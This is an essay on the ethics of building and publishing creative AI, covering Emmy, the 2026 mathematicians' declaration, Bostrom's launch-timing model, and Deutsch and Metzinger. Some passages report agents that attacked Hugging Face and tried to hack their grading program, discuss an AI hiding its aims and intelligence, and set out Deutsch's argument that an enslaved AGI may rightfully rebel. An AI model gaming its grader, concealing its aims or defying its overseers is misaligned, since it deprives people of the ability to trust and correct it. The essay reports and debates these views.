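David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, turned to music software because he couldn't write the opera he had promised. The commission, for the Cornell New Music Ensemble, dates from about 1981, according to the University of California Academic Senate's *David Howell Cope*. Garcia (2015), in *Algorithmic Music*, reports that Cope wanted a program to produce music in his own style, so that he could object to it and write what he would have written instead. But he couldn't say what his style was, so he built a program that would work out a style from existing scores and called it Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or Emmy.

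New Music USA's *Emily Doesn't Care If You Listen* (2011), an essay by the conductor Noah Stern Weber, gives Cope's summary of how Emmy worked. The program took a composer's pieces apart and looked for what Cope called signatures, the shared features that marked the style. It preserved these and put compatible parts together in a new order. Given Bach's six Brandenburg Concertos, Emmy would return a new work in the same style, without anyone having to specify what makes music sound like Bach. Cope thought the results seemed artificial because Emmy never broke a rule on purpose, as Bach sometimes did when it made the music better.

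Emmy helped Cope compose. He told Garcia that the opera took about two days once the program was ready, though the premiere came eight years after the commission. He also noticed from Emmy's imitations of his work that he had been borrowing a good deal from the Hungarian composer György Ligeti without realizing it, and he changed his style as a result. In this case, at least, the machine didn't discourage the person whose work it imitated.

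Cope then gave Emmy the works of dead composers, and it produced thousands of pieces, including 5,000 chorales in the style of Bach. On one day he received rejections from two record labels, one that published only contemporary music and one that published only classical music. When he found a publisher, he couldn't find a willing pianist, so a mechanical piano played the first album. Its first three reviewers complained about the stiff playing.

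The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organised a listening test at the University of Oregon. The pianist Winifred Kerner played three pieces in the style of Bach, one by Bach himself, one by Emmy and one by Steve Larson, a music scholar. The audience had to say which was which. They picked Emmy's piece as the real Bach and thought the computer had written Larson's. Larson, whose admiration for Bach was "deep and cosmic", told *The New York Times* that he found it very disconcerting that a program could fool people.

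The test was small, with one concert and one piece by each composer. A listener guessing at random had a one in three chance of choosing Emmy's piece as the Bach. The audience also judged who had written the music, not how good it was, and a careful imitation may well sound more typical of Bach than an unusual piece by Bach himself. But these listeners clearly couldn't tell by ear whether a person had composed a piece, though many people had assumed they could.

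Emmy impressed and dismayed Hofstadter. He said that it forces people to ask where great works of art come from and how deep they really are. His only comfort, a small one, was that Emmy had no style of its own and depended on earlier composers. If music is mostly made of riffs, the short patterns that jazz players reuse, Hofstadter said, then "to my absolute devastation, music is much less than I ever thought it was."

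This resembles Weizenbaum's fear, because in both cases the machine damages people's idea of what they are. But Emmy didn't make music shallower. If Bach composed largely by rearranging patterns, that was already true more than two centuries before Cope wrote his program. If Bach did something deeper, Emmy's success shows only that an imitator can get a similar sound by an easier route, much as a forger can copy a painting without the painter's ideas. A builder who held back for Hofstadter's sake would be protecting a belief about music. She might think that worthwhile, since what people believe about a piece is part of what they get from hearing it, but she would be keeping them from evidence about whether the belief is true.

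### Why Cope stopped

Cope did give Emmy up, though accounts differ about when and why. In a note quoted by New Music USA, he wrote that he retired the program in January 2003, for many reasons but mostly out of a "desire to get on with my life". Gizmodo's 2010 article *Emily Howell, The Composer Who Obviates Inspiration* says he had destroyed it six years earlier, after controversy. In the most often repeated version, he deleted Emmy's database in 2004 or 2005 because a program that could compose without end made each piece seem worthless. In none of these accounts did he act out of fear of harm, and Emmy posed almost no danger.

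The argument from endless supply deserves attention whether or not it was Cope's main reason. Bach left a few hundred chorales, few enough that a keen listener can get to know them and two strangers who love them can argue about the same one. Nobody will get to know 5,000 imitations, or have much reason to prefer one to the next. Each might be pleasant, but none is likely to become a piece that people share. Even a good one would hardly be worth learning if Emmy could produce another 5,000.

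This is a reason to release only some of the machine's output, which is easier than not building the machine. Cope could have chosen ten chorales and thrown the rest away, as composers do with their sketches. Deleting the database went further because it closed Emmy's catalogue for good, as death closes a human composer's. But limiting releases works only while one person controls the supply. If a thousand people have the program and each publishes only ten favourites, listeners will still face 10,000 new pieces.

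Cope did not stop building either. His next program, Emily Howell, drew mainly on music Emmy had composed, and he wanted it to develop a completely new style. Anyone who thinks composing belongs to people would find this worse than Emmy, which only imitated. Cope evidently had no such objection. He told Garcia that computers were creative beyond question, and that the hard things were consciousness and intelligence.

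Emily Howell's music still needed a lot of human work. Weber compared the score of one piece, *Land of Stone*, with the commercial recording. In 275 measures he counted at least 12 additions or cuts, 29 modifications and 68 edits, along with 17 errors, some of them impossible to play. In one place, a single plucked harp note was marked to grow louder and softer. Nicole Paiement, who directed the recording, said that the players had adapted what wasn't working and that Cope had more or less become the "computer-composer". Weber concluded that music composed by a computer alone was still a long way off.

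Weber also retells a story Cope told *The Times* of London in 2009. A professor heard a piece by Emily Howell at a lecture and told Cope it was one of the most beautiful he had heard in a long time. After learning how it was composed, he said he could tell from the first minute that a computer had written it, because it had "no guts, no emotion, no soul". If this is accurate, he valued the same music less once he knew its source. But Weber points out that nobody has identified the professor and that the story comes only from Cope, whom it flatters.

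Such a change of mind may be more than prejudice. Weber thought listeners take a performance to be an exchange with a composer. He compared them to a man who spends a delightful evening with a woman he meets at a party and later learns that his friends had paid her. The man has good reason to feel differently about the evening, even though it happened as he remembers it. If Weber is right, listeners lose something real when machine music passes for a person's. An honest label would prevent the deception and let listeners who want a human composer find one. It wouldn't help composers whose audiences don't care who wrote the music, and Weber worried about them too. He thought living composers, who already struggled outside universities, could not compete with music that was so much cheaper and faster to produce.

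### The mathematicians' declaration

Many mathematicians think their field would lose a lot if machines took it over, even though a proof is either correct or incorrect and people don't generally read one for the exchange with its author. On 11 September 2026, Tao published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Tao was one of the 25. Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which took thousands of AI agents 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* describes the 166-page paper as containing little of the explanation mathematicians usually provide.

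The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object that companies use famous problems as a benchmark, whereas for mathematicians solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, anyone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found a new idea, and other mathematicians would spend years discussing and simplifying it until a student could learn it from a textbook. Supervisors likewise give students problems mainly to develop their skills. The medallists fear that if machines produce answers ever faster, solutions will stop being a sign of understanding. There would be many more true statements, but fewer people who understand why they are true or can think of the next question.

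Hofstadter was upset by what Emmy suggested about human composers, whereas the medallists are worried about a practice that needs students, teachers and time. The Riemann proof that November gave them a good example. Computers had certified it, but *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, from The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about asking why, and that the proof doesn't answer this at all. James Maynard, who had signed the declaration, thought that the proof might rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people properly understood it.

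More than 7,200 people had endorsed the declaration by 16 September, but Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, did not. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but rejects ranking understanding above solving problems. He says some mathematicians work on problems to gain understanding, while others, himself included, seek understanding mainly to solve problems. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both kinds, and he doesn't want to tell half of them that they have the wrong temperament.

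For people like Gowers, the loss may be greater. Someone who wants to understand the Riemann hypothesis could start from a machine's proof, however badly written, but someone who wanted to be the one to solve it would have lost that chance for good. Gowers's own group in Cambridge had tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how people do it, and language models then succeeded without such insights. He says one of the group's main motivations has disappeared, though he still considers the work interesting and valuable.

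Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two sharper replies. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts that the medallists' objections won't age well. He argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which takes up thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. He adds that finding longitude at sea was once a great scientific challenge with large rewards, and nobody now regrets that satellites do it. The comparison suits people who just want an answer, like the sailors, most of whom wanted to know where they were and didn't care about the astronomy. But it assumes that mathematics is like navigation, which the medallists deny.

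M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results, but blames his own profession. Universities have long judged mathematicians by counting their papers, and he finds it strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it so efficiently. He wishes the medallists had demanded a change in those rewards. This is a strong argument against treating the machine as the sole cause. If hiring committees gave credit for explaining a proof as readily as for finding one, large numbers of machine proofs might create work for mathematicians, since somebody would have to explain them.

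The Hindustan Times article is more dismissive. It compares the medallists with Socrates, who worried that writing would weaken people's memories, and notes that fears about calculators and ballpoint pens also proved mostly unfounded. But it also cites a 2011 study by Betsy Sparrow of Columbia University and her colleagues, who found that search engines had become a main form of external memory. So Socrates may have been right that a new tool changes what people remember, even if most people think the change was worth it. The medallists are also concerned about more than memory. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the medallists, said that being dropped on the summit of Everest is very different from climbing it.

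### Not building, or limiting use

The medallists do not ask anyone to stop building. They write that AI could enhance and speed up real mathematical study, and that the outcome depends largely on the decisions of the people who control it. The Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which more than 150 professors backed, comes closer to refusal. It urges mathematicians to consider the ethical consequences of their research and, if necessary, withdraw from harmful work, according to Geo News' *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026). The harms it lists include warfare and mass surveillance, so its argument is not only about creative work.

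Most of what the medallists want would only require companies to use the machines differently. A company could wait to release a proof until it has a readable version, as Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal said Alpöge should have done. It could also credit earlier work properly, or stop using the most famous problems as advertisements. People can also set limits for themselves. Peter Scholze, one of the 25, says in an endorsement quoted in *End of Civilization News* that he thinks about his mathematical ideas without AI, just as he doesn't want AI to educate his children.

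It is harder to say whether a company should keep a solution secret so that people can go on looking for it. Gowers's childhood suggests that it needn't. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with the case of cubes, and didn't know that Euler had settled that case over 200 years before. He failed, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, and he later understood that topic much better than he would have otherwise. The existence of Euler's proof didn't make the attempt less useful to him, and students learn from solved problems all the time. The difficulty comes later in a career, when a researcher needs a reason to spend five years on a question that a machine might answer within days, and an employer willing to pay her to do it.

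Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* is based on conversations with more than 20 mathematicians at a congress in July 2026. Many were optimistic about their own work, at least for the near future, and argued that AI doesn't change why people might want to do mathematics. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, expected machines to become far better than professionals very soon and was pessimistic about the profession. The two views are compatible, since people still play chess even though any of them would lose to a computer. But chess players can find an audience for games between humans, and it is less obvious who would pay people to prove theorems that machines can prove better.

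Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto argues that nobody can stop people from pressing a button to prove theorems. According to Monitor.hr's *Samo da se ne preračuna*, he thinks we should be delighted if a problem can be solved for the price of a good dinner, because what matters is understanding the proof, not where it came from. The critic Zvonimir Šikić objects that Litt assumes the profession will adapt but doesn't show how. That is a fair criticism, but it is a better argument for paying people to explain and teach than for leaving the machine unbuilt.

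Protecting one activity by refusing to build a machine also means giving up everything else the machine could do. Cope could have given up Emmy and lost only music in the style of dead composers. But the companies' machines do much besides mathematics, so refusing to build them for mathematicians' sake would mean losing whatever they could do for medicine. A limit on use can apply to one activity alone. Even Weizenbaum's objection to machine therapy seems to require only keeping the machine away from patients, though RAND's *A Computer and Its Man* reads his book as opposing certain kinds of research as well.

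The case for not building is strongest when just knowing that a machine can do the work is enough to cause the loss. Hofstadter didn't need to hear 5,000 chorales to be dismayed, and when Cope retired the program, Hofstadter couldn't forget the ones he had heard. Labeling the music or limiting the output would not have spared him. A builder who wants to prevent that kind of loss has to stop before anyone hears the first piece, and mathematicians passed the equivalent point in 2026.

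## Going ahead and building

Not building a creative machine avoids its dangers but also gives up its discoveries. People who want to go ahead often cite medicine first, because patients die waiting for someone to have the right idea.

### What waiting costs

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, started out as a biologist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure only a few years later, and that he survived an early cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, a delay of even three years would mean that many more families lose someone to a disease that could have been cured.

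The forecast that most cures will arrive within a decade is bold. In a conversation that the podcaster Joseph Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker pointed out that even a very clever machine can't learn about the world faster than experiments allow, and nobody can rush a randomised trial of a new drug. That makes the forecast less likely to come true, but it doesn't reduce the harm of delay. If testing takes eight years whatever happens, a drug that a machine invents one year later still reaches patients one year later.

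The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who spent much of his career warning about human extinction, has tried to calculate how much delay is worth accepting. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, so one could say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, reversing the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

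His calculation counts only people alive now, who he assumes have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes, medicine will keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 percent, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, and people will live another 1,400 years on average. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Building now then gives people longer lives on average than never building if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the risk of catastrophe, which is true for any risk below 97 percent. At a risk of 20 percent, people would live another 1,120 years on average with building, compared with 40 without it.

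The figure of 1,400 years is 1 divided by 0.0007 and doesn't come from medical research. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) reports that Bostrom called it perhaps "a quite conservative lower bound" in a November interview but offered no clinical evidence. The conclusion doesn't depend entirely on such long lives. If success added only 20 years, building would still be worthwhile at any risk below 33 percent.

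A builder can also wait and use the time to make the machine safer. In Bostrom's next model, the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year while people go on dying at today's rate. If a launch today carried a 20 percent risk and safety work cut that risk by a tenth each year, waiting one year would lower it to 18 percent, a gain of two percentage points. During that year, 2.5 percent of people would die of other causes. Four out of five of them would have survived the launch and lived for centuries, a loss of about two percentage points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel out, and the best wait is only 8.1 months.

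The exact formula for the best wait in years is t = (1/r) × ln(p(m + r)/(m − n)). Here p is the risk that a launch today kills everyone, m and n are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (0.025 and about 0.0007), and r is the rate at which the risk shrinks (0.105 if it falls by a tenth a year). On these assumptions, if the risk starts at 50 percent, the best wait is 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 18.6 percent.

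The results also depend on how much people care about the distant future. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a second set of waiting times, calculated by counting a year of life 3 percent less for each year it lies in the future.

| Risk of a launch today | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 10% a year, later years count less | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 1% a year, later years count less |
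|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 20% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | Launch at once | 29.1 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 14.3 years | 75.8 years |

Slow progress on safety can favour an early launch, because waiting then achieves little. But the results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the risk is 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, the best choice is either to launch at once or to wait 29 years, depending on that one judgement about later years. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

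He does draw a general lesson from it, "swift to harbor, slow to berth." Until a dangerous machine exists, safety researchers have to guess what it will be like. Once they have it, they can test it and even use it in their work, so he expects safety to improve fastest in the first months. He therefore favours reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it widely. An earlier pause might use up people's patience, shift the work to less scrupulous developers or become permanent. Amodei similarly thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones of the time, but he thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

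The medical argument may not require a general machine. Pinker doubts that anyone needs one, since specialised tools are usually more efficient. Bostrom accepts that simpler AI could produce a treatment for ageing. If people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years without AGI, he writes, it might make sense to put AGI off for 50 years. A builder who can make a machine that only designs medicines would therefore help patients and reduce the harm of waiting for more dangerous machines.

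### The people Bostrom leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström says he was shocked by Bostrom's paper. He objects that it ignores future generations, although Bostrom's earlier work made their importance famous. In 2003 Bostrom argued that if possible future people count too, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. So the new paper's conclusion depends largely on its decision to count only living people.

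A reader in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tested the decision to count only the welfare of living people by imagining that everyone in the world became infertile but lived happily until death. He argued that practically any politician would call this a catastrophe, yet by that standard nothing would have gone wrong. He added that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality.

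Bostrom replied that he holds this view of ethics only as one part of a more complicated view, but thinks it is worth working out separately. He also thinks it is closer to how governments behave than a view that counts all possible future people equally. Another reader supported him with a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest terms. Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk* quotes him making a similar defence. When an interviewer pointed out that extinction also means no more births, Bostrom said he was asking what would be best for people who exist now.

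Häggström's other objection applies even on those terms. He thinks that, if asked, hardly any ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI disaster for a chance to live to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone takes such a gamble, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. When a reader raised a similar point, Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, but somebody can still analyse the options to help him choose.

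A launch would risk everyone's life, whereas a heart patient who chooses surgery risks only his own. Bostrom acknowledges that the old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch than the young and healthy. If safety improves by a tenth a year, his formula implies that someone with five years to live should prefer a launch as soon as the risk falls below about 65 percent, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it falls below about 13 percent. Averaging over the two doesn't settle who may impose the risk on the other, so a builder could accept every number in the paper and still think that she had no right to launch.

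### Amodei's case for building carefully

Bostrom's formula takes today's risk as given, but Amodei (2026) argues that builders can change it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he recalls that before founding Anthropic he was haunted by the question of whether to work on AI at all. People around him sometimes talked as if building it carried a fixed chance of disaster. He came to believe that the chance depends heavily on what builders and governments do, so people have to ask how to build AI as well as whether to.

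He argues that whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the safeguards and on how the developers test them. The risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can see what is going on inside it, and whether they will hold it back if something looks wrong. He adds that carefully built machines may be among the best defences against carelessly built ones. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, though never zero.

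Amodei also expects a careful company to improve its rivals' practices, through what he calls a race to the top. Rivals can copy the safety methods it publishes, and they compete with it for staff. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He says that after a few such messages, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. A careful company could therefore lower the total risk even though it builds the dangerous technology itself.

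He admits that the race to the top works best if the careful company is in the lead, but that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made this problem the centre of his reply in December 2026. He argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that its example draws others into both races. This would be worthwhile only if the "top" were safe enough, and he considers it badly inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set a good example from second place.

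Bostrom's figures give a rough idea of how much risk this speed adds. If the risk is 20 percent now and falls by a tenth a year, a company whose success leads everybody to launch a year sooner raises the risk at launch from 18 to 20 percent. Its good example would have to cut the whole industry's risk by a tenth to offset that increase. Nobody has measured either effect. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission, while Mowshowitz thinks it does the right thing only some of the time.

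Mowshowitz accepts part of the argument. He agrees that builders can make the risks worse through mistakes and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but he has doubts about much more capable ones. The break-in at Hugging Face in July partly supports both men. Amodei expects that more capable agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He says that every leading company should act as if the break-in had happened to them, and that similar but less severe incidents have occurred at Anthropic. So builders' choices matter, but even a company that tries hard to be careful doesn't yet reliably make the right ones.

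Amodei considers it neither possible nor desirable to stop AI development, though he now wants the whole industry to slow down. He gives three reasons for continuing: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He adds about the third reason, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." This means that if safe building turned out to be impossible, neither the hope of cures nor the fear of rivals would justify carrying on.

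The promise depends on Amodei's ability to recognise that he was wrong. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build safely, or of why he expects that he would notice if it couldn't. Amodei has said in an interview that if anyone had AI equal to a country full of geniuses, people like him would know. Häggström answers that a machine with bad aims might hide both its aims and its intelligence. A company that has spent billions on a machine also has strong reasons to interpret doubtful evidence hopefully. The promise would be worth more if Anthropic said in advance which test results would make it stop.

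Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every country and company joined it. If he would, his main reason for building is that others will do it anyway, which is the replaceability argument. If he wouldn't, he needs to show that the benefits justify the risk even when nobody else is racing.

### Deutsch on creative machines as people

Amodei's safeguards depend on makers having the right to decide what their machine can think and do. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who founded the theory of quantum computing, thinks it would be wrong to treat a truly creative machine this way. He favours building one, but says it would be a person and that forcing it to work for us would be slavery.

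In his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch bases this on the philosopher Karl Popper's theory that new knowledge comes from guessing at explanations and then criticising the guesses. Even a child who copies an adult lighting a fire has to guess why the adult cuts a groove in the wood or gathers dry kindling. Deutsch concludes that anything that creates explanations, whether brain or machine, must do so in basically the same way, and that to understand it we would need the ideas we use to understand each other, including culture, disobedience and morality. He therefore calls all such thinkers people.

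In the conversation with Pinker, Deutsch said that a machine can't be both creative and obedient, because nobody knows in advance which ideas a problem will need. In 1900 no one would have said that the way to generate plenty of electricity by 2000 was to use uranium. An inventing machine that was unable to think about uranium could never have invented nuclear power. Pinker asked why the machine's goals couldn't be fixed even if its knowledge was free to grow. Deutsch answered that an inventor needs values to choose between steam, chemistry and sunlight, and that a machine that could never revise its values would eventually get stuck.

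Wiener had also thought that intelligence and obedience don't go together, and he took this as a reason for caution. Deutsch concludes that makers should give up on obedience. He writes that it would be wonderful to build a program that plays chess, but that creating an AGI that can't help playing chess would be as immoral as raising a child who can't choose a path in life. He thinks an enslaved AGI would have a right to rebel, and that a slave revolt is the most plausible way for AGI to end in disaster. To prevent one, he would give AGIs full rights and a place in society. Some would still become criminals, as some people do, but he estimates that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society.

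A builder who accepts this has a reason to go ahead, since she would be bringing a new person into the world, but she also has a duty to let that person refuse to work. She could no longer justify the project by the cures it would deliver alone, because the machine might prefer to write poetry instead.

Deutsch doesn't think that any existing system is a person. Engineers have improved chess programs by narrowing their search to moves that lead towards a fixed goal, whereas an AGI might decide halfway through a game to play for the most interesting position. He described AI as the opposite of AGI in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a talk at Cambridge. He told Pinker that ChatGPT isn't creative, and that producing something new isn't enough. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports his view that human thinking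 consists mainly of choosing one's motivations. He would be convinced if a future model solved the problem of quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it found the answer.

By that standard, the proofs of 2026 are impressive but inconclusive, because people gave the machines the famous problems to solve. Breaking rules isn't enough either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face disobeyed, but Amodei writes that they also tried to hack the program that graded them, and an agent that cheats to raise its score hasn't chosen its own goal.

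Pinker offers the best alternative to Deutsch's view. He argues that intelligence and goals are separate, so a machine could look for a new melody or a new cure without wanting freedom, unless somebody gave it that desire. He would rather have tools than rivals. The recent discoveries favour him on this point, since machines working on tasks that people gave them have found ideas nobody foresaw. Deutsch could answer that such machines will eventually reach a dead end. But he doesn't say when, so it is hard to see what evidence would count against his view.

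They also disagree about whether such a machine would feel anything. Deutsch says that it would, because a brain does nothing but compute, and a computer can carry out any computation that a brain can. He suggests that a person whose neurons were replaced one at a time with silicon chips wouldn't notice. Pinker replies that an onlooker wouldn't notice, but that for the person it might be like falling asleep, because experience may depend on what brains are made of. He doubts that anyone will ever settle the question, so a builder may have to act without an answer.

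### Metzinger's moratorium

Deutsch himself would forbid trying to evolve an AGI from ape-like programs in a virtual world. If the attempt succeeded, he writes, it would be the most immoral experiment in history, because we don't know how to do it without causing vast suffering along the way. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger has a similar fear about a much wider range of research. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), he calls for a worldwide ban until 2050 on all research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it.

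Metzinger argues that nobody should risk increasing the amount of suffering in the universe without very good reasons. Conscious machines might one day far outnumber human beings, and some might suffer in ways that we couldn't imagine or even detect. Science has no good theory of consciousness, or of suffering that would apply to machines, so nobody can calculate the risk, and the harm might be irreversible. He also holds that preventing suffering matters more than increasing happiness. He would lift the ban early if research gave good enough answers, but he worries that this research might itself create the first machine that suffers.

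Metzinger proposes four conditions that a system must meet before it can suffer. It must be conscious. It must have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences a pain as its own. It must be capable of states that it wants to end. And those states must seem real to it, so that it can't recognize them as representations that its own mind has produced. If he is right, engineers might be able to prevent suffering in intelligent machines by leaving out any one of these conditions. But he also sees a commercial temptation to include all four, because a machine that can't escape a bad state has a powerful motive to learn.

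Some writers reject the ban. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls Metzinger's argument unsound as it stands and says it rests on a category error. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) is more sympathetic and mentions another fear behind such proposals, that people would subject machines to old atrocities such as torture and slavery. Deutsch also fears that machines would be enslaved, but he would free them, whereas Metzinger would not create them yet.

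Deutsch and Metzinger disagree about which machines matter morally. Deutsch thinks a machine that can create explanations is a person, and that experience inevitably comes with general intelligence. Metzinger sees no necessary link between intelligence and consciousness, so a rather stupid machine might suffer intensely and a brilliant one might feel nothing. His *Should we fear* (2018) had already urged politicians to learn the difference between artificial intelligence and artificial consciousness. Metzinger's proposed ban would therefore allow a creative machine as long as its makers weren't aiming at consciousness or knowingly risking it, though Deutsch would say that any truly creative machine must have experience.

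They also differ about what to do when nobody knows. Deutsch's comparison with children makes the risk seem ordinary, since people don't need a guarantee that a child will be happy before they have the child. But parents know a good deal about what hurts a child, and the child can cry, whereas the maker of a new kind of mind might not recognise its pain or know how to stop it. Metzinger doesn't find the natural precedent reassuring either, because he regards the evolution of animals as an explosion of suffering and wants to avoid a second.

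If a company had a machine that proved theorems on request, Deutsch would ask whether the machine could choose its own problems. If it couldn't, he would see nothing wrong with continuing to use it. Metzinger would ask whether it had a self that could suffer, even if it never asked for anything.

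## Whether to publish or teach the method

Someone who has decided whether to build a creative machine must still decide what to tell other people about it. Leonardo da Vinci gave an early argument for telling them nothing. In about 1506, in a passage of *The Notebooks of Leonardo da Vinci*, he wrote that he knew how to stay under water for a long time but would not describe the method, "by reason of the evil nature of men". He thought people would use it to sink ships and drown everyone aboard. He was willing to explain other methods, in which the diver breathes through a tube held up by cork or air sacks. He wrote that these were not dangerous because the mouth of the tube stays above the water, where presumably a ship's crew could see it. So he objected only to teaching people how to approach unseen. He also kept studying the subject. On the same sheet, according to Museo Galileo's *Water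 as Microscope of Nature*, he analysed how fish swim in the hope of helping people swim better.

Leonardo had not always kept secrets for such good reasons. Vezzosi and Sabato, in *Codex Atlanticus, 909v*, contrast the note with a page from his youth on which he wrote, "Do not teach and you alone will excel." The secret was a plan for divers to sink enemy ships by surprise, using iron screws from the building site of Florence cathedral. He meant to capture the commanders and ransom them, and he reminded himself to get a notarised contract for half the money first. He stayed silent in both cases, so we can't infer his motive from his silence alone. We can't infer a company's motive from its secrecy alone either, because secrecy that protects the public also protects the company's profits.

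### Information hazards

Leonardo's worry is an example of what Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, calls an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information that could do harm or help someone else do it. The information may be specific, like the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, or only a general idea, because a capable developer can work out the details. Showing that a nuclear bomb is possible, for example, makes it more likely that somebody will build another. Repeating what is already public can also be risky. There are countless ways to do harm, and an enemy has to search for the effective ones, so a lecture on a country's worst weaknesses makes the search easier.

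A method is usually more dangerous than any one thing it produces. Suppose a machine designs a new poison and somebody publishes the formula. Toxicologists can study that poison, governments can ban its ingredients, and hospitals may find an antidote. But if somebody publishes the method for building the machine, readers can make poisons that nobody has seen, and invent another whenever an antidote appears. They can also design medicines. Because a method also has greater benefits than any one product, its greater danger doesn't prove that publishing it is wrong.

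The number of people who could use the method also matters. Suppose that one in 100,000 of them would use the machine to commit mass murder. If n people can build it, the chance that at least one would use it this way is 1 − 0.99999ⁿ, or about 1 percent for 1,000 people, 63 percent for 100,000 and almost 100 percent for a million. The rate is invented, but for any rate above zero the danger grows as the method spreads.

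Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as though it did not exist, because ignorance has its own dangers, which are frequently worse. Suppression can also backfire, since an enemy who notices that someone is hiding an idea may decide it is worth having. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by a former British intelligence officer, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Bostrom adds that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and quotes Arthur Kantrowitz's remark that access to secrets is the main source of many insiders' power.

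Secrecy doesn't necessarily make fast progress safe. Bostrom imagines a country that can keep only its newest generation of weapons secret, while everything older leaks. If it brings out a new generation every two years instead of every ten, it remains one generation ahead, but its enemies also advance five times as fast. A company whose methods leak after a delay is in the same position.

### OpenAI's retreat from openness

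In a December 2015 interview, OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman said that anything the group developed would be available to everyone, not just to a company like Google. The interviewer asked whether this would help a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that because most people are good, many AIs would restrain the occasional bad actor. But nothing could stop a single, vastly more powerful AI, he said, if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

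The blogger Scott Alexander (2015), in *Should AI Be Open?*, answered with a story. In the 1920s, the leading thinkers and financiers fear that one nation will monopolise the atomic bomb. Their physicists find a kind that needs no uranium and can be made from car parts, but the slightest mistake in building it blows up a hemisphere. To prevent a monopoly, the elites send instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed. In the story, a monopoly would have been less dangerous than giving everyone the instructions.

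Alexander then describes a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI for years before switching it on, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral is faster because he skips the tests. Dr. Good's only hope is that the best researchers join her and give her a large lead. If she publishes her results, Dr. Amoral downloads them and catches up at once, so the most careless person in the world determines how soon an AI is switched on.

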